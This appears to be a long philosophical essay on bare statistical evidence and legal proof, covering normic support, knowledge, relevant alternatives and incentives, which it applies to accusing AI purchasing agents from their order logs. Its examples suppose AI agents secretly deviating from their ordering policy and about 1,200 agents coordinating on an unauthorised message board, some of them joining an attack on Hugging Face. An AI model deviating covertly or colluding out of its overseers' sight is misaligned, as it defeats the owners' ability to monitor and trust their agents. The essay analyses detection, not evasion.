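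Smith argues in *Justification, Normalcy and Randomness* that if you toss 100 coins you know to be fair, no sequence would require more explanation than any other. You therefore can't justifiably believe in advance that any particular sequence won't occur, even 100 heads. It follows that you can't justifiably believe there will be between 42 and 58 heads either, even though the probability is over 90 per cent, but only that this is very likely. Smith admits that this may seem too sceptical, and that it threatens beliefs based on thermometers and scales, whose readings also vary at random.

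He defends it with a lottery in which the organisers assign each ticket a sequence of 100 heads and tails, then flip 100 fair coins to choose the winner. Suppose your ticket has 59 heads and your friend Bruce's has 58. If you were justified in believing that the number of heads would be between 42 and 58, you would have a reason to pay Bruce to swap. But the tickets have the same chance of winning, so paying would be irrational.

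This argument depends on knowing that the coins are fair. Suppose instead there is a one-in-a-million chance that all the coins have two heads. The ticket for 100 heads then has about a one-in-a-million chance of winning, while any other ticket still has less than one in 10³⁰, so you would be wise to pay for the swap. Someone who wonders whether a coin is biased is in the same position.

Lange (2008) points out that 20 heads in a row is exactly as likely as any other sequence but much less likely than getting ten heads and ten tails in some order. There are 184,756 sequences with ten of each. That explains why 20 heads in a row stands out. It is evidence of bias because a two-headed coin would be certain to produce it. If one coin in a million has two heads and the rest are fair, the odds that you have a two-headed coin are about even after 20 heads in a row, over 1,000 to 1 after 30, and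 about 5 × 10²¹ to 1 after 92. After 92, almost anyone would conclude that the coin has two heads.

On a strict reading of Smith's account, a run of 92 heads wouldn't entitle anyone to conclude that the coin is biased. If the coin is fair, the run needs no special explanation. If the coin has two heads, that explains the run, but the presence of such a coin may itself need explaining. Even if it doesn't, neither possibility needs more explanation than the other, so the run doesn't normically support bias, however long it is.

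### A log that could just happen

The same reasoning applies to every AI agent that follows a random policy. A compliant purchasing agent sends 38 or more of its 200 orders to supplier X about 9 times in 100,000, and nothing has gone wrong when it does. One could trace each order to the random number that produced it, but that is no more a special explanation than tracing each coin toss to the way someone flipped the coin. So a likelihood ratio of 1,420 gives no normic support for deviation, and no higher ratio would either. The group accusation also lacks normic support, since any given agent on the message board could simply be one of those that took no part in the attack.

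Neither repair helps the accuser much. Di Bello counts a coincidental match as an explanation because it adds something to the bare claim of innocence. Saying that the policy happened to choose X 38 times adds nothing to what the log already shows. Silva notes that a lottery machine isn't malfunctioning when it draws the number 12, even though it nearly always draws something else. Nor is a random policy malfunctioning when it produces a rare log. Under Silva's standard, the accuser could trust the logging software, because its function is to record orders correctly, but she would learn only where the orders went. She would also need to know that this agent had a goal-directed disposition to favour X.

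On the strict reading, then, we can never conclude from a run of throws that a coin is biased, or from a log that a random agent has changed its policy. We can say only that it is overwhelmingly probable. To allow such conclusions, we have to drop the rule that the possibility of pure chance always prevents proof. But if we instead count a high enough probability as proof, we will have to convict a randomly chosen prisoner once the yard is large enough, with a million attackers, say, and one innocent man.

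Approximate normic support can avoid both results. If a fair coin seemed to land heads 92 times in a row, the reason would far more likely be a trick by the thrower than chance, so the run gives approximate normic support to the claim that the coin is biased. The number of prisoners in the yard doesn't affect the case against the prisoner, because if he is innocent he is still just the one who didn't attack.

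Whether an error would call for an explanation can depend on the length of the agent's log. Suppose that one compliant agent in a million has a recording fault that makes its log show far too many orders to X. If a compliant agent's log shows 38 of 200 orders going to X, chance is about 90 times as likely as such a fault to be the explanation. If the log shows 76 of 400, the probability of a result at least that extreme by chance is about 4 in 100 million, and a fault is about 24 times as likely as chance to be the explanation.

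| Evidence | Strict normic support | Approximate normic support |
|---|---|---|
| Witness who says the bus was blue | Yes | Yes |
| Fleet figures, or presence in the yard | No | No |
| Cold hit, if laboratory mistakes are much commoner than chance matches | No | Yes |
| 38 of 200 orders to X | No | No |
| 76 of 400 orders to X | No | Yes |
| One order to X that the policy allows | No | No |

The approximate version agrees with what most people think about coins, and it distinguishes a long log from a single order, even one that the policy allows only once in 1,000 times. But it has the same defect as it did for DNA. By this measure, the log of 400 orders supports the accusation only because the recording software sometimes fails. If the agent's owner replaced it with software that never failed, the log would be more trustworthy but would no longer support the accusation.

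A single order has strict normic support only if the policy gives X zero probability. An agent following that policy could never order X, so either the agent deviated or the log is wrong. If the log is wrong, something must explain the error, just as something must explain how stolen goods got into an innocent shopper's bag. But language models usually give every possible token some probability, so an agent whose policy is to sample from such a model could answer any accusation by saying that its action happened by chance.

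## Knowledge and relevant alternatives as requirements for proof

An accusation based on an unusual log could be false because the log came about by chance. Any accusation could be false in some way, since witnesses can lie and cameras can fail, so a court that finds against anyone ignores some of these possibilities. Several philosophers have tried to say which possibilities a court may ignore, and most start from ideas about knowledge.

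### Knowing that someone is guilty

The philosopher Sarah Moss argues that legal proof requires knowledge. To convict the prisoner, the jury would have to know that he attacked the guard. Moss thinks it can't know this from the count alone, just as you can't know from the odds alone that your lottery ticket lost. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.99 probability of losing, the same as each prisoner's probability of guilt. You can't tell from these numbers which ticket won or which prisoner is innocent. Sensitivity and safety are two attempts to say what beliefs based only on such odds lack, but Moss's claim doesn't depend on either.

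A civil court only has to find that a claim is more likely than not, so requiring knowledge seems too demanding. Moss answers that people can know probabilities. Just as you can know that it will probably rain, a civil court has to know that the defendant is probably liable. Pardo (2026), in *Legal Epistemology and Legal Proof*, points out that a verdict can then meet the standard and still be mistaken. A court can know that a company is probably liable even though the bus belonged to someone else.

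In criminal trials the difficulty remains that, as with sensitivity, no wrongful conviction could ever have met the standard of proof, because proof would require knowledge of guilt and nobody can know that an innocent person is guilty. Gardiner thinks a good account should allow strong but misleading evidence to satisfy the burden of proof.

The civil version also weakens the comparison with lotteries. You surely know that your ticket probably lost, even if you don't know that it lost. By the same reasoning, a court that knows 80 of the 100 buses are blue seems to know that a blue bus probably hit the pedestrian. Moss wants one explanation to cover every standard of proof, so she must explain why the court lacks even this weaker knowledge.

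Her reason is partly moral. Under what she calls the rule of consideration, someone forming a belief about a person should often keep in mind that this person may be an exception to the statistics. A juror who takes that possibility seriously doesn't even know that the defendant is probably guilty. Smartt (2020), in *Reconsidering the rule of consideration*, argues that we should reject this rule and that Moss's account depends on it. Without the rule, Moss can still explain why bare statistics don't justify a conviction, but not why they don't win a civil case. The rule also fits the Blue Bus case awkwardly, because it concerns beliefs about people and the defendant there is a company.

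### Which ways of being innocent matter

Gardiner keeps the idea that evidence has to rule out alternatives but doesn't think that proof requires knowledge, as Ho (2025) notes in *Should We Be Convicting People We Don’t Believe to Be Guilty?* On this account, an alternative is a way the accusation could be false, and it is relevant if the standard of proof doesn't allow a court to ignore it. The accuser has to rule out every relevant alternative, and a stricter standard makes more of them relevant. In a civil case, the accuser has to rule out only the "preponderant" ones. Pardo quotes several descriptions of these, such as the most usual ways for such a claim to be false, or the ones that a judge would most expect to see.

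In Cohen's rodeo case, the possibility that A was one of the 499 people who paid is relevant on any of these descriptions. The organisers' own count shows that 499 people paid, and it does nothing to rule out that A was one of them. A photograph of A on top of the fence would do much more to rule this out. A might still have paid and climbed the fence for fun, or the photograph might show A's twin, but a court could ignore these possibilities unless something in the case suggested them.

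The account also explains a case of Gardiner's in which a laboratory spoils the DNA samples of a child's two possible fathers. The remaining analysis makes it 90 per cent likely that one of them, Tom, is the father. That is well above the usual figure for clear and convincing evidence, the standard for a paternity suit, but nothing rules out the other man, who is the obvious alternative.

The witness to the bus accident is harder for the relevant alternatives account to explain. She gets the colour wrong one time in five, so a mistake about the colour seems to be one of the most common ways for her report to be false. If that alternative is relevant, her testimony doesn't prove the case. If it isn't, a possibility with a probability of 0.2 is irrelevant when it is the witness's mistake but relevant when it is the red company's share of the buses. One could reply that her testimony is at least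 about whether the bus was red, but then "ruling out" an alternative can't mean making it very improbable, and the term needs another definition.

This raises the suspicion that philosophers call an alternative relevant whenever they want the accuser to lose. In *Evidence, Risk, and Proof Paradoxes*, Fratantonio makes a similar complaint about everyone who tries to solve the puzzle by finding some further quality that evidence needs. They start from the verdicts they want on the fleet figures and the witness, then look for a quality that would produce those verdicts. By contrast, those who treat proof as a matter of probability start from a value, accuracy, and work out what courts should do to promote it.

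Fratantonio sets three requirements for any quality of evidence that a standard of proof might demand. Witness testimony must have the quality and bare statistics must lack it. A standard that demands it must manage the risk of mistaken verdicts, which is the purpose of such standards, and must also be feasible. Fratantonio argues that none of relevant alternatives, safety and normic support meets all three requirements.

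Fratantonio also doubts that lotteries are a good guide to trials. The lottery case concerns whether a belief is a good one, whereas the bus company case concerns whether a verdict is just. People's views on lotteries are also less settled than philosophers assume. In one set of experiments, participants thought the belief that a ticket had lost was better justified when the lottery was larger, but they were no more willing to call it knowledge. None of this favours bare statistics, because Fratantonio still assumes that a high probability isn't enough for proof, and recommends first asking which values a verdict should serve.

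### How much a civil case demands

Pardo thinks that Moss and Gardiner come closer than most philosophers to describing American civil courts, because both accounts compare alternatives. In his view, jurors also compare the two sides' explanations of the evidence, and in a civil case the side with the better explanation wins.

But he thinks both accounts demand too much. A party with the better explanation doesn't also have to rule out the other side's, and American courts don't have to consider alternatives that neither side has raised. Moss's version would also distribute mistakes unfairly. Suppose 100 plaintiffs each have a case that is 60 per cent probable, but no jury knows that its defendant is probably liable. All the plaintiffs would lose, though about 60 of them should have won. The mistakes wouldn't always favour defendants, because a person accused of a crime sometimes has to prove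 a defence by a preponderance of the evidence.

Pardo denies that there is a paradox. It arises only if the company's market share measures the strength of the evidence and the standard of proof is a probability. He rejects both assumptions and thinks the famous examples leave out too much for anyone to decide them. He adds that American law draws no general distinction between statistical evidence and other kinds. In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), workers claimed unpaid wages for time spent putting on and taking off protective gear, and the Supreme Court let them use an average to prove how long each had taken.

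The decision shows that courts do not always reject such evidence. But the appeals court in Shonubi's case required "specific evidence" of what he had carried, so American judges have sometimes drawn the distinction that Pardo says their law lacks. We can also add details to the prison example until no useful evidence is missing. Someone who judges proof by comparing explanations would then have to say whether "he joined in" is a better explanation than "he was the one who refrained". If it is better because it is 99 times as probable, they still have to explain why that probability is not enough to convict.

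Pardo thinks knowledge matters in trials as a goal rather than a requirement. Suppose the police plant cocaine on a man who, unknown to them, has cocaine of his own, and a jury convicts him because of the planted drugs. The verdict is true and the evidence seemed sufficient, but the verdict is still flawed because the jury was right only by luck.

### Whether a jury can tell that it knows

Two juries could hear equally convincing evidence, one against a guilty defendant and the other against an innocent defendant who was carefully framed. Only the first jury would know that its defendant is guilty, but neither could tell which position it was in. If both were told to convict only if they know the defendant is guilty, both would convict.

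A defender of the knowledge requirement can answer that people often can't tell whether they are following a rule. A driver with a faulty speedometer can break the speed limit without realising it, and the limit still applies. That is a fair answer if the requirement describes a successful verdict, but it helps less if jurors are supposed to use the requirement to decide a case.

Ho sees no convincing reason to require knowledge for a criminal conviction and proposes justified belief instead. Judges should ask whether someone would be justified in believing the defendant guilty on the evidence before the court. They shouldn't simply consult their own beliefs, because they may know things the law doesn't let them consider. Under some legal rules, such as a presumption of drug trafficking, a judge may have to convict even though the evidence wouldn't justify believing the defendant guilty.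 Ho thinks such rules compromise the rule of law.

Both juries can answer Ho's question, and would answer it correctly. But dropping the knowledge requirement removes the easiest explanation of what is wrong with bare statistics. Most people accept that the odds can justify believing that your lottery ticket lost, even if they deny that you know it. An account of proof based on justified belief therefore needs a theory of justification on which the odds alone don't justify that belief.

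### Belief that survives new information

Günther (2025), in *Probability of Guilt*, takes such a theory from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb. A court should find someone guilty only if it is rational to believe that he is guilty, and rational belief needs a probability that is stable as well as high. A claim A is stable if

P(A given B) > 1/2 for every piece of information B that is compatible with A and has some chance of being true.

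A rational person believes a claim if it is stable, or if it follows from something stable that she believes.

The prison yard case has 100 possibilities, one for each man who might be the innocent one, each with a probability of 0.01. Prisoner 1 is guilty in 99 of them. Suppose the jury learned that the innocent man was either prisoner 1 or prisoner 2. This is compatible with prisoner 1's guilt, but it reduces the probability of his guilt from 0.99 to 0.5. Because 0.5 is not above 1/2, his guilt is not stable, and it would not be stable with more prisoners in the yard either.

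This also avoids a contradiction. If a probability of 0.99 were enough for belief, the jury would have to believe that each of the 100 prisoners was guilty and also that one of them was innocent.

In a comparison case, a witness saw prisoner 1 attack, and the testimony makes his guilt 0.99 probable. If the only possibilities are that he is guilty or innocent, no information compatible with his guilt can reduce that probability below 0.99, so the jury can believe the witness.

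The result depends on how one divides the possibilities, and Günther accepts that rational belief is relative to that division. If the jury in the first case considered only whether prisoner 1 was guilty or innocent, the statistics would pass the test as easily as the witness's testimony does. Günther uses 100 possibilities because the evidence is the same for every prisoner.

But a fine division can undermine a good witness too. Take the route with 50 blue and 50 red buses, and the witness who is right 80 per cent of the time. After she says that the bus was blue, each blue bus has a probability of 0.016 and the red buses together have 0.2. Suppose the Blue Bus Company's records then show that all its buses except number 7 were in the garage. A blue bus could still have hit the pedestrian, but the probability is now only

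0.016 / (0.016 + 0.2) = 0.07.

If the court distinguishes individual buses, it can't rationally believe the witness either. If it distinguishes only colours, it can believe her, but it can also find against the company because the company runs 80 per cent of the buses. To reach the usual verdicts, the court has to distinguish individual buses in one case and only colours in the other. That choice needs a justification as much as the choice of relevant alternatives does.

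### When the statistics pile up

Ross presents a puzzle for anyone who thinks that statistics can never be enough. The Blue Bus Company runs 75 per cent of the buses on a route. The bus that caused an accident left tyre marks and a hubcap, and there are figures on how many of each company's buses have such tyres and hubcaps. If having the tyres makes a bus no more or less likely to have the hubcap, the probability grows like this:

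| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a blue bus |
|---|---|---|
| Blue company runs 75% of the buses | – | 0.75 |
| Tyres found on 90% of blue buses and 5% of red ones | 18 | 0.98 |
| Hubcap found on 96% of blue buses and 2% of red ones | 48 | 0.9996 |

Each item is a statistic about a fleet, but it seems perverse to award the victim nothing. One could add more items until refusing her compensation became absurd. Ross gives a criminal version too, in which a prisoner from the yard also matches DNA on a knife from the scene, with a 1 in 10 million chance of a coincidental match.

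The puzzle is less troubling for someone who relies on likelihood ratios, because the accident left the marks and the hubcap behind. If a red bus had caused it, there would have been only a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding both. The puzzle is harder for Moss and Gardiner, since a red bus with those tyres and that hubcap could still have caused the accident.

They might reply that such a bus probably doesn't exist. If the red company has 25 buses on the route, the expected number with both features is 0.025. By contrast, the rodeo certainly had 499 people who paid, and the yard certainly has one innocent man, however many attackers there are. This suggests that an alternative is relevant if somebody or something probably fits it. We could apply that test without first looking at the verdict.

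Ross argues that dividing the statistics among several sources shouldn't matter. Winning three lotteries of 100 tickets each is as unlikely as winning one lottery of a million tickets, and it would be strange to know that you hadn't won all three small lotteries but not that you hadn't won the large one. But the large lottery certainly has a winner, whereas if the same 100 people enter all three small ones, there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance that anyone wins them all. It is less clear whether this difference matters to knowledge.

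Ross suspects that it doesn't, and offers a psychological explanation instead. Tyre marks and a hubcap make it easy to picture a blue bus hitting the victim and hard to picture a red one. That fits the experiments in which mock jurors were reluctant to find against a defendant when they could easily imagine the defendant's innocence. But if this is the only difference between the two kinds of case, people's reactions to the original examples are suspect as well.

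### The unusual run and the ordinary draw

About 500 of the 1,200 agents on the unauthorised message board took no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If someone accuses an agent only because it was on the board, the possibility that it was one of those 500 is a relevant alternative that the evidence does not rule out.

When someone accuses the purchasing agent on the basis of its whole log, the obvious alternative is that the agent complied and produced an unusual run of orders by chance. Suppose there are 100,000 such agents and one in 1,000 deviates by sending 20 per cent of its orders to supplier X. About seven deviating agents and five compliant ones would then have logs with exactly 38 of 200 orders going to X. The possibility that this agent is one of the five compliant ones is as relevant as the possibility that A is one of the 499.

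If 76 of 400 orders go to X, about four deviating agents would have such a log, but the expected number of compliant agents with one is only 0.002. Chance is then no longer the most common reason for a false accusation. The software may have recorded the orders wrongly, the agent may choose a supplier only once for every ten orders, or its owner may have given it an instruction that the accuser doesn't know about. These become the relevant alternatives, and the accuser can investigate each of them, whereas she couldn't investigate chance.

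But asking whether any compliant agent probably fits the log has the awkward consequence that whether the log proves the accusation would depend on how many other agents were running. In a population of 45 million agents, about 2,000 deviating agents and one compliant one would have the log with 76 orders to X. The probability that a given agent with such a log complied is still about 1 in 2,000. Yet there may now be a compliant agent with that log, so each agent with that log is in the same position as a prisoner in a very large yard. One could judge relevance by the proportion of compliant agents instead of their number, but then the possibility that the prisoner is innocent would also become irrelevant once the yard was large enough.

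When an accusation concerns one order, the alternative is that the order was an ordinary draw from the policy. If a fault forces one decision in nine to X, ordinary orders to X increase in proportion to forced ones as the log grows. In a log of 20,000 decisions, nearly 1,800 of the roughly 4,000 orders to X would be ordinary. The alternative therefore stays relevant however long the log is, and nothing in the log rules it out. An accuser who picks the right order does so by luck, like the jury that relied on planted cocaine.

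A longer log can even weaken the accuser's case if the policy gives X only one order in 1,000. Among 200 orders, about 22 would be forced to X and probably no ordinary orders would go to X. Among 20,000, about 2,200 would be forced to X and 18 would be ordinary orders to X. The probability that any one order to X was forced is 0.99 in both logs, but only the longer log almost certainly contains orders that fit the alternative.

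Moss's civil standard gives a different answer, because the accuser would need to know only that the order was *probably* forced. If she knows that a fault is responsible but not how often it occurs, she has to estimate its frequency from the log. The fault forces more than half of the orders to X only if X receives more than 2/11, or about 18.2 per cent, of all orders in the long run. In the log of 200 orders, X's share is 19 per cent with a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, which is too imprecise for her to know that the long-run share is above 2/11. If 4,000 of 20,000 orders went to X, the share would be 20 per cent with a standard error of only 0.28 points, and she could know that it is. A longer log would therefore prove the accusation against every order to X, including the 1,800 or so that were ordinary. To avoid this, Moss would have to extend the rule of consideration from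 people to an AI agent's orders.

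## Incentives and fairness as reasons to refuse bare statistics

Even if philosophers agreed about which evidence gives a jury knowledge, courts would still need a reason to insist on such evidence, because refusing good statistics produces more mistaken verdicts. Enoch and colleagues don't think knowledge is a good enough reason. They say sensitivity explains why people distrust bare statistics, since a court that relied on them would have reached the same verdict if the accusation had been false. But they think only the effect on people's behaviour can justify a rule against bare statistics.

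### Whether courts should care about knowledge

Enoch and his co-authors ask which of two criminal justice systems you would want your children to live under. System A convicts people only when the court knows they are guilty. System B ignores knowledge but is less likely to convict an innocent person. They would choose B, and they describe a preference for A as a kind of fetishism.

In *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, Enoch, Fisher and Spectre compare knowledge at trial to entertainment in a university class. A professor has a reason to be entertaining if it helps students learn, but that reason comes entirely from the value of learning. Likewise, a court has a reason to seek knowledge if this makes its verdicts more accurate, but only for the sake of accuracy. They allow that knowledge could break a tie between two equally accurate systems.

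Bare statistics present a different choice from the one between A and B. If a court keeps its probability threshold and also requires knowledge, it will convict fewer people, so the added requirement can't directly cause more convictions of innocent people. In the prison yard case, the court would acquit the innocent man along with the 99 attackers. Enoch and his co-authors offer a better example for this situation when they ask how many more murders and assaults, resulting from wrongful acquittals, you would accept so that courts could have knowledge. It is hard to justify accepting any for that reason alone.

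Still, there seems to be something wrong with a juror who says, "I don't know that he did it, but we should convict him." The Israeli judge Aharon Barak told Enoch and his colleagues that he looked for certainty when judging a case, and would acquit if he were convinced only that there was a 90 per cent chance of guilt. Enoch and his colleagues make room for this attitude with John Rawls's distinction between designing a practice and acting within it. People who write the rules of baseball can consider television ratings, but an umpire calling balls and strikes should not. Similarly, the people who design a legal system could aim at accuracy while jurors refuse to convict without knowledge. But if the designers tell jurors to require knowledge, they have built that requirement into the system after all.

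### A sanction that falls either way

The legal scholar Chris Sanchirico argued in 2001 that character evidence weakens the incentive to obey the law. Someone deciding whether to commit a crime can't change his past, so evidence about it will be the same whatever he decides. Enoch and colleagues apply this to John, who is outside a stadium deciding whether to buy a ticket or climb the fence. If 98 per cent of the crowd are climbing and the court relies on that figure, it will convict him even if he buys a ticket. If hardly anyone is climbing, the figures will help to clear him even if he climbs. His choice has almost no effect on whether the court punishes him, so the threat of punishment gives him little reason to buy a ticket.

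The strength of an incentive depends on two probabilities. If d is the probability of a sanction for someone who breaks the rule and f is the probability for someone who complies, breaking the rule raises the expected sanction by

(d − f) × sanction.

The threat deters someone who cares only about his expected punishment if this amount is greater than what he would gain by breaking the rule. Since only the difference between d and f matters, a court that punishes everyone gives people no more reason to comply than a court that punishes no one. *Minimizing Errors, Maximizing Incentives* (Ganuza, Gomez and Penalva, 2010) similarly restates the incentive problem between a court and a person who might cause harm in terms of the court's two kinds of error.

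In Cohen's rodeo, climbing the fence saves a spectator the price of one admission whether or not the court relies on the count. If the court refuses to rely on it, a climber pays nothing and a ticket buyer pays for one admission. If the court makes all 1,000 spectators pay, the climber pays once and the ticket buyer pays twice. The organisers would also have less reason to issue tickets if they could collect from everyone without them.

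With numbers as close as Cohen's, a single spectator's choice could change the verdict. But if each of the other 999 is equally likely to pay or climb, the chance that one spectator's choice would matter in this way is only about 2.5 per cent.

Before the match, John wants to know whether the court will punish him if he buys a ticket. If he climbs the fence and is tried, the sensitivity of the evidence against him depends on whether the court would have punished him if he had bought one. Because these two questions correspond, Enoch and colleagues think it is no coincidence that sensitive evidence usually gives people good incentives.

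They acknowledge that the match is imperfect. John might keep his ticket as proof, or a camera might film him climbing the fence, so his choice could still matter in a court that accepts statistics. Using someone's record against him may weaken his incentive to obey the law now, but it also gives people a reason not to acquire a record. Evidence of motive is also fixed before the crime, and few people object to it. One could reply that motive alone is rarely enough to convict, so the verdict still depends on what the person does.

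Enoch and colleagues see no practical reason to refuse statistical evidence when relying on it doesn't weaken incentives, or when other benefits outweigh the harm. In *Sense and “Sensitivity”*, Enoch and Fisher therefore suggest that whether a court admits such evidence should depend on the type of offence.

### The bus company's reasons to take care

The argument is much weaker for the Blue Bus Company. The other spectators will climb the fence whether or not John does. But if the company prevents an accident by training its drivers better, there is nothing to sue over, so it has a reason to take care even if courts rely on the fleet figures.

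Suppose that 80 of the 100 buses are blue and that a witness is the only evidence an accident can leave of which company was responsible. The table shows how much of the damages each company saves by preventing one of its own accidents.

| How courts decide | Blue company saves | Red company saves |
|---|---|---|
| They refuse the fleet figures | 0% | 0% |
| The company with more buses pays everything | 100% | 0% |
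| Each company pays its share of the fleet | 80% | 20% |
| They follow a witness who is right 80% of the time | 80% | 80% |

When there is no witness, refusing to use the fleet figures gives neither company an incentive to drive carefully, which is worse than relying on them. The main problem with relying on them is that the red company can drive carelessly at its rival's expense. The witness is no more reliable than the figures, but her evidence gives both companies a strong incentive to drive carefully.

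Enoch and colleagues treat the effect on bus companies as an open question. In *Statistical evidence and incentives in the law*, Hawthorne, Isaacs and Sridharan (2021) say that Enoch and colleagues' account of incentives is mistaken in important ways. They also argue that incentives support liability based on statistics much more strongly in lawsuits over toxic substances than in the bus case.

Ronald Allen made a different objection, that bus drivers don't think about the rules of evidence while driving. In *How to Theorize about Statistical Evidence (and Really, about Everything Else)*, Enoch (2021) replies that incentives can affect people who never think about them. Some people imitate others who have thought about them, and an organisation's procedures can respond to costs even if none of its members does. For example, a company that pays for its accidents might buy better brakes even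 if its drivers know nothing about the lawsuits.

### Sanctions in the supplier example

The same calculation works for the purchasing agent. Its policy sends 10 per cent of orders to supplier X, and the suspected deviant policy sends 20 per cent there. The table compares three rules for sanctioning an agent after 200 orders. The third rule is to sanction every agent in the group because most of them deviated.

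| Rule | Chance of sanction if it complies (f) | Chance if it deviates (d) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 or more orders to X | 0.00009 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 31 or more orders to X | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Sanction the whole group | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With a threshold of 38, a sanction deters deviation only if it is at least about 1.5 times the gain from deviating. With a threshold of 31, a sanction slightly larger than the gain is enough, but the rule would sanction about 100 of every 10,000 compliant agents instead of about one. No sanction on the whole group would be large enough to deter deviation, because each agent would receive it whether or not it deviated.

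The threshold of 38 is less effective against smaller deviations. An agent that sends 15 per cent of its orders to X has about a 7 per cent chance of reaching it. If the gain is proportional to the number of extra orders, the sanction needed to deter this agent is nearly five times as large as the one needed to deter an agent that sends 20 per cent.

Penalising every order to X, unlike sanctioning the group, ties the penalty to the agent's own behaviour, but it also gives the owner a reason to make the agent use X less often than the policy requires. Suppose each order to X costs the owner $10. Over 200 orders, an agent that sends 20 per cent to X would cost about $400 in penalties, an agent that sends the required 10 per cent about $200, and an agent that never uses X nothing. The owner therefore saves $200 by bringing the rate down from 20 to 10 per cent, and another $200 by breaking the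 policy and not using X at all. This happens because the penalty also falls on orders that are normal under the policy, which make up about half of the deviating agent's orders to X.

The whole-log test gives the owner almost no reason to avoid X altogether, but it doesn't detect an agent that never orders from X. The accuser could fix this by also flagging any log with no orders to X, which would add almost no false alarms.

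### Punishing firms that have complied

A threat can be useful even when everyone it punishes is innocent. As it deters more deviation, a flagged agent becomes less likely to have deviated. If the threshold of 38 deters all deviation among 100,000 agents, about nine will still reach it by chance, and every sanction will be a mistake. If one agent in 1,000 deviates instead, the rule will flag about 67 deviating agents and nine compliant ones, so a flagged agent will have deviated with probability 0.88.

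The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter described an extreme version of this in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). A group of firms agree to limit their output to keep prices high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce. The price falls if a firm cheats by producing too much, but also if demand is weak. Whenever the price falls below a set level, all the firms increase output for a fixed period, which lowers everyone's profits, and then go back to cooperating.

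If this threat is strong enough, no firm cheats. The firms can work this out, so when the price falls, they know weak demand is the cause. They punish one another anyway, because a firm that expected the others to overlook low prices would start cheating.

To see how this works, suppose the price falls below the trigger 5 per cent of the time if all the firms comply and 25 per cent of the time if one of them cheats. A price war costs each firm $10 million. Cheating then raises a firm's expected loss by

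(0.25 − 0.05) × $10 million = $2 million,

so the threat deters any firm that would gain less than that. The firms pay for this with an average loss of $500,000 each per period, although none of them ever cheats. If they cancelled the wars because everyone was innocent, the expected loss from cheating would fall to zero.

A price war hurts every firm but still gives each one an incentive, because each firm's output affects the price. But in a very large group, such as the agents on the unauthorised message board, one member's behaviour may have almost no effect on the outcome.

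Green and Porter's model also shows why incentives can't replace proof. A court that punished a defendant it knew to be innocent would do wrong, however well the threat worked. Enoch and colleagues avoid endorsing such punishment because they treat incentives as a reason to refuse some evidence, not as sufficient grounds to convict. But firms can start a price war without accusing any firm of cheating. Someone who ran purchasing agents could likewise suspend every agent that reached 38 orders without claiming that any particular one had deviated.

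### Respect for the accused

Some writers object to relying on bare statistics because they think it is unfair to the accused. David Wasserman argued in *The Morality of Statistical Proof and the Risk of Mistaken Liability* (1991) that a court fails to respect someone as an individual when it infers what he did from what his associates did, or from his own past. Such an inference ignores his ability to act differently. Using statistics to diagnose a disease isn't disrespectful in this way, because patients don't choose their diseases.

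Wasserman's argument suits the prison yard, where the innocent man may have been the only one who decided not to attack. But a juror can believe that the other 99 prisoners freely chose to attack, and using the figures to estimate what the defendant did doesn't imply that he had no choice. The argument fits the bus case poorly, since the fleet figures help to identify a bus rather than predict that anyone will drive badly.

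Adams (2023), in *Bare Statistical Evidence and the Right to Security*, connects the problem to a right to security. On one version of this idea, people who obey the law should be able to count on that to protect them from punishment. If a court would convict John even if he had bought a ticket, he has a complaint whether or not the threat of punishment would have affected his choice. This seems a stronger objection than Wasserman's, but the right can't be absolute, because a mistaken witness can also lead a court to convict someone who obeyed the law.

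### Public acceptance of verdicts

Charles Nesson, who devised the prison yard case, gave a different defence of the courts in *The Evidence or the Event?* (1985). He thought courts should aim for verdicts that the public will accept as accounts of what happened. People who take a verdict to mean that the prisoner attacked the guard learn that attacking guards leads to punishment. The lesson is less clear if they take it to mean only that the evidence made his guilt probable. As Enoch and colleagues summarise his view, the most accurate verdict is often also the most acceptable one, but it may not be when the evidence is statistical.

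This explains why courts might prefer a witness to fleet figures when both give a probability of 0.8. But the two verdicts are equally likely to be wrong, so if people have more confidence in the witness, the courts are benefiting from the public's failure to notice the risk of error. Shaviro objects that inaccurate verdicts do moral harm even if they have no effect on future behaviour. In a rape trial where the defendant says the woman consented, a wrongful conviction punishes an innocent man for a terrible crime, while a wrongful acquittal can unjustly humiliate the victim.

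Enoch and his co-authors suggest that people who design a legal system may consider public trust, but that a juror who considers it when deciding a case might be committing a serious violation. On that view, Nesson's argument could support a rule that keeps bare statistics out of court, but it wouldn't entitle a juror to acquit someone because a conviction would look bad.

### Injustice to the injured

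Refusing statistics can also be unfair to the person who brings the case. Ross's *Justice in Epistemic Gaps* discusses workers who developed mesothelioma, an often fatal disease, after several employers had negligently exposed them to asbestos. Many doctors at the time believed that a single fibre could cause the disease, so only one employer might have been responsible. No worker could show which one, so all the workers would have lost under the ordinary rule for proving causation.

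In a series of decisions that began with *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), British courts made an exception. On Ross's reading, they accepted statistical evidence of increased risk in place of proof that a particular employer had caused the disease, so a worker could recover damages from any negligent employer who had materially increased his risk. An employer who paid could recover part of the money from the other negligent employers. Lord Bingham accepted that this might be unjust to an employer, but thought the injustice was "heavily outweighed by the injustice of denying redress to a victim". Ross also thinks the public would have seen dismissing every asbestos claim as unjust, so concern about public acceptance can favour statistics too.

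Every employer in these cases had been negligent, as had the companies in the market-share cases over DES, but in the bus case one company may have done nothing wrong. Ross nevertheless argues that dividing the damages by fleet share is fairer than dismissing the claim. Suppose the damages are $100,000, and the Blue Bus Company has 65 per cent of the buses and the Red Bus Company 35 per cent. If the court dismisses the claim, the victim is wrongly denied all $100,000. If it divides the damages, the company that didn't cause the accident wrongly pays $35,000 or $65,000.

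By this measure, making the Blue Bus Company pay everything would be better still. The company would wrongly pay $100,000 in 35 per cent of cases, an average of $35,000 per case, compared with $45,500 in wrongful payments from dividing the damages. The case for dividing them is stronger over many accidents, because each company then pays for roughly the harm its own buses cause.

Ross adds that companies could install trackers cheaply. If a company could reasonably have recorded where its buses were and chose not to, it is partly responsible for the lack of evidence and has less reason to complain about the use of statistics. He also imagines a route where one bus in 10,000 belongs to a private owner and a single company owns the rest. The evidence is still a bare statistic, but dismissing the victim's claim seems much harder to defend. He cites an experiment in which mock jurors' reluctance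 largely disappeared when the probability was 99.9 per cent.

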